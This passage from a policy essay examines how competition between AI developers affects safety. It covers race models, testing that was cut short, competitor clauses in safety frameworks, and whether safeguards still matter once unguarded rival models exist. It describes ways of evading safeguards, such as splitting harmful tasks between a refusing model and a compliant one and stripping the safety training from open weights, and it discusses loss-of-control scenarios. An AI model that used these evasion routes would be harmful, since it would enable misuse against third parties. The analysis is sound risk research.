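The exception is a company already at the limit of performance, where any further gain is prohibitively expensive. It can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so risk falls. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the limit. A moderately careful company can still take more risk to improve performance. In rare cases a safety breakthrough can even raise total risk, although Modeling Cooperation says this requires quite restrictive assumptions.

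Something similar could happen with the safeguards on a closed model. A developer may offer a stronger hacking model to more customers because its filter catches most requests for exploits. That could still be worthwhile, but the filter's accuracy alone wouldn't show whether risk had fallen.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that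 a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions.

In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, the rivals of a restrained lab slow down only partially, and risk falls much less than if the same rule bound everyone.

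Gan estimates that three competing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule for all the labs would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If the labs kept racing but each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

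These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. He also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of competition so that they would choose to. The model can therefore show what competition of that strength would do, but it isn't evidence that real competition is that strong. Gan's more robust result is that if every lab published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and labs would slow to the coordinated pace. He acknowledges that real releases come late and leave much of the research private. The catastrophe he models is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't cover misuse by criminals who download an open-weight model.

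*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest can hold both firms to a safe pace. In between, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends heavily on the firms' expectations. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but no rate of progress is enough to rule out racing.

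In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found instead that knowledge of capabilities increases danger, because the teams in their model choose only once and knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use this knowledge to respond when a rival speeds up. Their model is more realistic for companies that release AI models every few months.

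The hope that firms will restrain each other depends on the threat of a disaster that would ruin them. A wave of ransomware attacks would mostly hurt hospitals and other companies, and the developer whose model made the attacks possible might lose very little. Firms have much less reason to restrain each other over ordinary misuse like this.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage causes premature releases, but that firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. Premature releases become more likely as the companies' technologies grow more alike, which is a concern when followers train on a leader's outputs.

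### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simple race game in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one in five chance of being the last.

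Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

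The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The experimenters randomly assigned the level of risk, but they did not control whether a player's opponent behaved unsafely or got ahead. An exploratory pattern in a short game is also weak evidence of how a company with lawyers, customers and a board would behave. The response to an opponent's last move is better supported, and it fits the worry that one developer's carelessness can spread to others.

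### When safety pays

Most of these models leave out customers and courts. In the model of a race between two teams, the only benefit of precautions is avoiding a disaster, and each increase in safety reduces a team's speed by an equal amount. In practice, safety can also attract customers, which is why car makers advertise their crash ratings.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe the commercial case for safety. Customers will pay more for safe products if they can tell which ones are safe. A company that sells unsafe products loses its reputation and may face lawsuits or burdensome regulation. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, it should take these consequences into account.

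The model of the two-team race can easily include customers and courts. Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the lead 0.05, so that the leader's safety would otherwise be 0.1. If customers' preference for safe products offset half the speed lost to precautions, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.2. Courts could have a much larger effect. If whoever caused a disaster had to pay damages equal to the full value of winning, the follower's expected payoff from undercutting would fall to 2(*s* − Δ) − 1. The follower would then have no incentive to undercut the leader at safety levels up to *s* = 0.73. An insurer that charged careless developers higher premiums would have much the same effect, but developers would pay in advance. These numbers are no more realistic than the original ones, but they show how much the pessimistic result depends on a careless winner paying nothing.

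Askell and her co-authors doubt that the existing incentives are strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers can't judge aviation software. Many of the people a model harms also aren't its customers. For example, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 because of a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A company that doesn't have to pay for harm to outsiders will spend too little on preventing it. Microsoft made this argument when it asked for regulation of facial recognition.

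The commercial case is therefore strong for some safeguards and weak for others. A bank wants a model that resists hijacking, because a hijacked model could cost it money. It gains nothing when the same model refuses to write ransomware for a stranger. GLM-5.2's safeguards, which held up better against hijacking than against requests for exploits, are roughly what one would expect from a developer that responds to its customers. (A single model can't show that this is the reason.)

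They also question how much being first is worth. A later entrant can benefit from the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. If these advantages are large, a developer loses less by testing for another month. But companies want to stay ahead even if the competition has no end point, and they are more tempted to trade safety for speed when the gap is small.

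Regulators can also penalize carelessness. The Future of Life Institute reports that five leading developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, although it says these have "weak teeth". In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. A violation could bring millions of dollars in fines, which is little for a company valued at $300 billion in 2025. Fortune described the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding, so OpenAI probably stood to gain far more from releasing it quickly than it would lose to a fine.

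### Shorter tests and late reports

The most detailed account of a developer cutting back its testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The testers had fewer resources and did less thorough work. OpenAI had also promised to fine-tune models, with extra training on specialist data, to see whether they could help with tasks such as making biological weapons, but the newspaper found that it had done this only for older, less capable models.

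*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. One current tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI disagreed, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automation had made testing more efficient and the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

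The report has some support from a named organisation, METR, which tested o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini. METR wrote that it had carried out its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It thought more effort would probably have drawn out higher scores. This confirms that one outside group was short of time, but doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

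Several companies also released models without the usual safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had not published a report by April 9, despite earlier promises to governments (Fortune, 2025). In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report and said that it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a report and claimed to have run internal evaluations, but gave no details (Nolan, 2025).

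The practice continued in 2026. On February 12 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. On March 5 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* describes as probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks. OpenAI published a report for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for the Pro version.

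A developer that publishes no safety report may still have tested its model, but outsiders can't check. The developer also has less commercial reason to invest in safety, because customers can't reward precautions they don't know about.

Other decisions went the opposite way. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. In June, OpenAI also gave METR (2026) wide access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account, but it had far more access than a few rushed days with simple tools.

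### Did rivals cause the cuts?

The best evidence that rivals led OpenAI to shorten o3's testing is the Financial Times report, whose sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. People involved in the testing could well know this, but they were anonymous and may not have seen how executives made the decision. That same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The clause is strong evidence that OpenAI takes its rivals into account, but it applies to future releases, so it can't explain why o3's testers had so little time.

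The companies' other explanations are also plausible, but they don't account for everything. Automated tests are faster than manual ones, so a shorter schedule doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Developers now release many updates to existing models, and repeating six months of work for each would make little sense. A company with no close rival might still rush a product out to please investors. But automation doesn't explain why testers complained that the work had become less thorough, and Google's claim that old evaluations were enough is hard to accept for a model that more than doubled its predecessor's score.

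The missing reports are weaker evidence of pressure from rivals. OpenAI has released its Pro models without separate reports since at least o3-pro, which looks more like a habit than a response to any particular competitor. xAI was trying to catch up and had no strong record of safety reporting to depart from. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in a crowded market, but every developer that published its report on time was also launching in a crowded market.

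The cases of restraint don't refute the race models either. Mythos Preview was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building exploits when Anthropic restricted it, and Armstrong and his co-authors would expect a developer with a clear lead to be careful. OpenAI's generosity to METR is harder to reconcile with the models, because competition had not eased by June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

Competition probably contributed to OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025, but there is no good basis for saying how much. The newspaper's sources named Google as one of the rivals, and the Future of Life Institute ranks Google among the three most careful developers, so the pressure on OpenAI came partly from a company with a similar approach to safety. Better evidence would have to come from the developers' own records. The case would be much stronger if they showed that testing regularly got shorter in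 the weeks after a rival's release and recovered when the rival fell behind.

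## When safeguards still reduce risk after a less guarded model is available

Once a rival releases an equally capable model that refuses nothing, a careful company's filters seem to burden honest customers without protecting anyone. Several developers rely on a version of this argument in their safety policies.

Once a less guarded model is available, the argument that safeguards no longer reduce risk is fairly strong for skilled criminals, who can compare models and run one themselves. It is weaker for people with less skill or determination. It mostly fails for accidents, because a careful company's model can harm its users whatever the company's rivals do.

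### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the difference between that total and some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare for a developer to estimate the total reliably, but it can test whether people do better at a dangerous task with its model than without it.

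How much risk a new model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. In a made-up example, criminals would carry out 10 serious attacks a year without AI, 20 with today's models and 21 after a new release. The new model adds one attack a year compared with today's models, but the total is 11 higher than without AI. Other possible baselines include a human doing the same task, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

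*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) found that developers were inconsistent about whether their baseline included existing AI models. If the baseline includes them, each new model can look safe while total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if each release raises risk by 5%, the risk more than doubles in 15 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last one.

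A fixed baseline has problems too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes that a company holding itself to 2023 risk levels could fall behind less careful rivals. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Whichever baseline a company chooses, it should report the increase in risk in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

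Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate about open-weight models. Marginal risk is how much these models add to misuse beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already allow. To assess it, an analyst has to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

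In February 2024, Kapoor and his co-authors judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged that open models added a lot of risk in fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an image model to a particular victim and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. The judgment about software flaws needs redoing, because they knew of no evidence at the time that criminals had used open models to search for flaws, and the open models of 2026 can build exploits.

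OpenAI made a comparison of this kind for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with open and closed models. That version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. This result is reassuring about gpt-oss's capabilities, but it doesn't show that attackers already had the same help, because o3's safeguards restricted their access to its abilities.

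### How many attackers switch

To decide whether its safeguards still matter, a developer needs to compare how many attackers would get help if it kept them with how many would if it dropped them. Both estimates should assume that the unguarded rival already exists.

Suppose 100 attackers want help that either of two models can give. Sixty switch to the unguarded model and get it. The other 40 stay with the careful developer, whose safeguards block 90% of them, so 4 get help, for a total of 64. If the developer dropped its safeguards, all 100 would get help, so the safeguards stop 36 attackers even though most have switched. If 95 switched, the safeguards would stop only 4.5 on average.

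If a fraction *s* of attackers switch to the less guarded model and the safeguards block a fraction *b* of the rest, the safeguards stop *b*(1 − *s*) of all attackers. The table adds three variations, all with invented figures.

| Situation | Get help if safeguards stay | Get help if safeguards go | Stopped by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unguarded rival | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 60 switch | 64 | 100 | 36 |
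| 95 switch | 95.5 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 60 switch at first, and half of those blocked then follow | 82 | 100 | 18 |
| 60 switch, but the rival's model is good enough for only half of them | 34 | 100 | 66 |

In the fourth situation, safeguards can lose value over time. A refusal may send an attacker looking for another model, and the safeguards achieve less with each attacker who finds one. The last situation matters most to a developer with a lead. If its model can do things that the rival's can't, dropping the safeguards also helps attackers who had already switched to the rival's model, because they can come back to the better one. For example, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, so it was not a substitute for that task.

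The example treats all attackers as equally dangerous, which overstates the safeguards' benefit. Suppose 10 of the 100 are experts who each do 20 times as much damage as a non-expert. If all 10 experts and 50 of the non-experts switch, the safeguards still stop 36 attackers but prevent only about 12% of the damage. A developer that reports how many requests it blocked could therefore mislead readers about how much harm it prevented.

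### The case that most of them will

According to the GovAI brief, total misuse risk stays the same after a developer drops its safeguards only if attackers know about the unguarded model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

Saxe (2026) makes a strong case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that serious attackers will switch to open-weight models. They have little reason to rely on a closed model whose developer employs teams to detect and block them. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can make them more useful by removing the safety training and adding training in attack skills. On this view, refusals mostly hinder defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can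 check their software before releasing it.

Safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. In July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to analyse an attack on the company by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempt to build an exploit and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The defenders used open-weight models instead.

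Attackers who follow the news can probably learn about unguarded models easily, since Anthropic and Axios have both publicized GLM-5.3's hacking ability. But attackers don't always compare models carefully. Williams and her co-authors suggest that some would choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they hadn't heard of. If the famous model's developer lowered its safeguards, these attackers would get help they would otherwise have missed.

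Some evidence suggests that switching models is easy, at least for a company. Revolut, a financial technology firm, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Revolut has technical staff and a large bill to reduce, so its switch is better evidence about organised crime groups than about a teenager with a laptop.

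Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That conclusion would be convenient for Z.ai, but the framework also describes a way around the barrier. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and people who lack the skill to do this themselves can then download it. They would still need hardware, or a hosting company willing to run the altered model for them.

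Not everyone with a dangerous purpose moves to an open model. CBS News reports that Anthropic found users using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. This case doesn't show what proportion of such people switch, because Anthropic sees only those who stay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

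As the Claude case shows, a closed model's developer can also identify the people it blocks, report them and study their methods, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Tse and his co-authors suggest that developers of open models could use abuse seen on closed services to infer how people misuse downloaded copies. If all attackers moved to open models, the closed model's developer would stop few of them and everyone would lose that information.

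Saxe wants powerful hacking abilities to be widely available in closed models, but with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. These are safeguards too, and they interfere less with legitimate work than refusals do, so his argument supports a narrower conclusion than "safeguards do little". He also noted in July 2026 that attackers had not transformed their operations with AI despite having had it for several years. But by the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, the open-model advocate Nathan Lambert was asking *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

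Fake sexual images may be the clearest case in which safeguards on new models achieve little. Kapoor and his co-authors write that people will keep misusing image models that are already public, even if future ones have robust protections. The software is widespread, cheap and good enough to make such images. They see more promise in removing the images from social media and cracking down on models built to produce them.

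### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

An attacker can use more than one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that accepts them could do more together than either alone. It paired three versions of Claude 3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 with six weaker open models. The tasks were writing code with deliberate security flaws, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images and writing manipulative posts for simulated social media users.

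Claude 3 Opus never succeeded on 300 examples of flawed code, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, complied but succeeded only about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded in 43% of cases. Splitting the work into parts and giving them all to the same model did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement came from combining the two. Jones and his co-authors didn't jailbreak Claude, and it didn't have to produce anything malicious.

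The size of the gain varied. Adding Opus raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 24% to 50%, but Mixtral 8x7B's only from 25% to 31%. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with Opus. For explicit images in unrealistic settings, neither image model exceeded 2% alone, but together they reached 30%. Combinations of stronger models usually did better, which suggests that the problem will grow.

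These percentages are rough. GPT-4 graded the code, Claude generated the programming and hacking tasks, and nobody attacked a real system. Jones and his co-authors also didn't try every way of jailbreaking the capable models, so a jailbreak might have worked better for some tasks. But a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for modest grading errors to explain.

The result shows that an open model can make someone else's guarded model more dangerous, so the guarded model's developer can't assume its own model adds no risk. It also shows that refusals protect less than they seem to, since the attackers got useful help with requests that looked innocent. Limiting who can use the model, or monitoring an account's whole pattern of activity, might work better than checking each request for obvious malice.

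Jones and his co-authors did not test whether two unguarded models would help an attacker more than one, which is the main concern in the GovAI brief. That seems likely when the models have different strengths, but the gain could be small when they are nearly identical. Either way, developers should repeat their misuse tests when an important rival model comes out, because a model that was safe alongside older alternatives may become unsafe when attackers can combine it with the new one.

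Researchers now normally expect attackers to use both safeguarded and unguarded models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers have a weaker open model without guardrails and a stronger closed one with them. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless-looking outputs from even a strongly safeguarded model can make the open model more dangerous.

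### Why public weights change the calculation

If the unguarded rival model is closed, its developer can still add safeguards. In the first example, 64 attackers got help. That number would fall to 10 if the rival's safeguards were as good as the careful developer's. Public criticism, a lawsuit or a new regulation might lead the rival's developer to add them within weeks. If the developer has published the model's weights, the 60 attackers who switched to it can keep their unguarded copies, and others can get copies later.

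In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

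Once a model's weights are public, the provider also can't monitor how it is used, and filters become optional. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" (quoted in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). In the formula, *b* is then close to zero for anyone willing to make the effort to avoid the filters.

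A few safeguards can keep working after a model is released. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than safety methods applied after initial training did. But an attacker can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering was also ineffective in one attempt with gpt-oss, and it may be a poor way to prevent hacking, because the same knowledge helps people defend networks. Methods that try to make a trained model forget dangerous material are even weaker. Tse and his co-authors report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples can defeat some of the best methods.

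A developer that loosens the filters on a closed model in response to a rival's release can tighten them again if the result is bad. But if it publishes its own weights because a similar model is already public, it can't take them back if the two models turn out to be less similar than it thought.

Tse and his co-authors nevertheless say that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Z.ai would benefit if regulators accepted this, but the reasoning is sound for a model that really adds nothing, and Kapoor and his co-authors, several of whom are independent academics, reason similarly. The framework also limits when developers can use this argument. It says that the threshold for dangerous capabilities should be lower for open models than for closed ones, that developers should test what a skilled attacker could do with the weights,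 and that small increases in risk can add up across releases. If those cumulative increases were ignored, Z.ai could use GLM-5.3 as the baseline that makes its next model look harmless.

### Accidents grow with the number of users

Dangerous medical advice from one chatbot is just as harmful to the person who receives it when another chatbot gives worse advice. Williams and her co-authors therefore expect accidental harms, such as encouraging suicide or worsening a mental illness, to increase with the number of people who use poorly guarded models. A careful developer's safeguards still reduce these harms after a rival releases a less guarded model, because the two companies mostly serve different people at any given moment.

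In another invented example, two companies each have 10 million users. A model seriously harms one user in 100,000 without safeguards and one in a million with them. If only one company has safeguards, 10 of its users and 100 of its rival's are seriously harmed, 110 in all. If that company drops its safeguards, the total rises to 200.

The careful company might lose customers who find its safeguards irritating. If half its users moved to the rival, the total would be 155 accidents, which is more than 110 but fewer than 200. In this example, the company could never reduce accidents by dropping its safeguards to keep its customers. A more realistic company might be able to remove only a filter that annoys many people and prevents few accidents, which would be sensible whether or not it had a careless rival.

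Open weights also make accidents harder to fix. Users who retrain a model for an ordinary purpose can unintentionally weaken its safety training. If the original developer publishes a fix for a flaw, it reaches only those who install it. A company that builds a service on an open model may therefore need to run its own safety tests, even if the developer tested the original well.

### Loss of control

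Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. This could happen inside a company that never released the model, so the availability of a rival's model does not justify weakening safeguards against loss of control.

The GovAI brief gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. If a second model has the same risk and the two are independent, the chance that at least one causes such an event is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or 1.99%. If safeguards reduced the second model's risk to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1.1%, a reduction of nearly half, even though the first model's risk stayed at 1%.

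Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar methods. If both models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, and one failure were enough for a disaster, the combined risk would be 1% and the second developer's safeguards would not reduce it. The real risk is probably between these two cases. Williams and her co-authors also worry that escaped models could exchange code or strategies, which would make two of them more dangerous together than the sum of their separate risks.

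A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives an example in which an extra developer adds little risk because the danger is already extreme. Each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and each such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The first AI built decides the outcome. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and a third raises it to 89.28%.

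That is a reasonable answer to the post, which originally claimed that one developer among three to ten would contribute between a third and a tenth of the total risk. Its author accepted the correction. But the calculation measures the effect of adding a developer, not of removing one developer's safeguards. Suppose one of two developers raises the chance that its AI is safe from 10% to 90%. If each is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 86.4% to 48%. So even a developer that adds little risk by joining a dangerous race can greatly reduce the risk by being careful.

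Tse and his co-authors leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Even if they are right, both open-weight and closed models could still cause loss of control. For misuse such as cyberattacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then how much they add. It treats loss of control differently because there is no earlier level of risk to compare it with.

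### Responsibility for harm that would happen anyway

The fact that a developer's safeguards make almost no difference doesn't by itself justify dropping them. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers learn that another laboratory is equally careless. This doesn't make their own work any safer, and few people would accept it as an excuse.

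Courts sometimes take the same view. Williams and her co-authors describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at that owner's mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would have to pay. The same reasoning might apply to AI developers when several models contribute to one person's injury, although the brief does not offer a full legal analysis. A developer that had installed a safeguard and later removed it would find it especially hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

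## Safety policies that allow weaker safeguards after a rival's release

Several developers have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. A provision in a safety framework that allows this is called a competitor clause. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compared their own risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They did not list xAI, which also had a framework.

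Clauses that allow weaker safeguards after a rival's release are fairly new. OpenAI's first framework (2023) and Google DeepMind's (2024) had no such clauses, and Anthropic's original policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency. By April 2025 all six companies had adopted broader wording.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI can release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI adds that it could require weaker safeguards if another frontier developer had a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.

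OpenAI must meet four conditions before lowering its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has such a model without comparable safeguards, and find that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. The change applies only to the kind of danger concerned, so a rival's release of a hacking model without comparable safeguards wouldn't let OpenAI loosen its rules on biology.

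The promise to stay more protective than a rival requires little when the rival's safeguards are weak. GLM-5.3 has no meaningful safeguards, according to the Anthropic analysis, so almost any refusal training would meet that standard. The limit on overall risk is then almost the only constraint, and OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase or give a date from which to measure it.

The clause also covers Critical models, whose development OpenAI otherwise promises to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, mentions only a "high-risk system".

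A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before a launch, an internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the factors it considers include the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI does not promise a special announcement when this factor affects a decision, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major launches. A careless rival could therefore make a launch look acceptable without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

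In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules. It has no competitor clause. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it covers smaller disasters than the older document does, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The older document is still in force, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

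A model released under the competitor clause would presumably have to satisfy both documents. That gives some protection, since the newer one is OpenAI's official framework under California law. But OpenAI judges what level of risk is acceptable, and it says it draws on market analyses and experience with other deployed models to do so.

The clause may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

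### From emergency exception to a new policy at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy had one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments.

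In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause that no longer required an imminent catastrophe. The new clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It would also keep "more conservative safeguards" than the other developer, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

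Anthropic's clause covered even rivals that were only about to pass a threshold, so Anthropic could have used it based on a forecast, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the situation its policy describes has already occurred.

The clause stayed in the policy through 2025, but the summary that opens Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary could easily have thought the commitment was unconditional.

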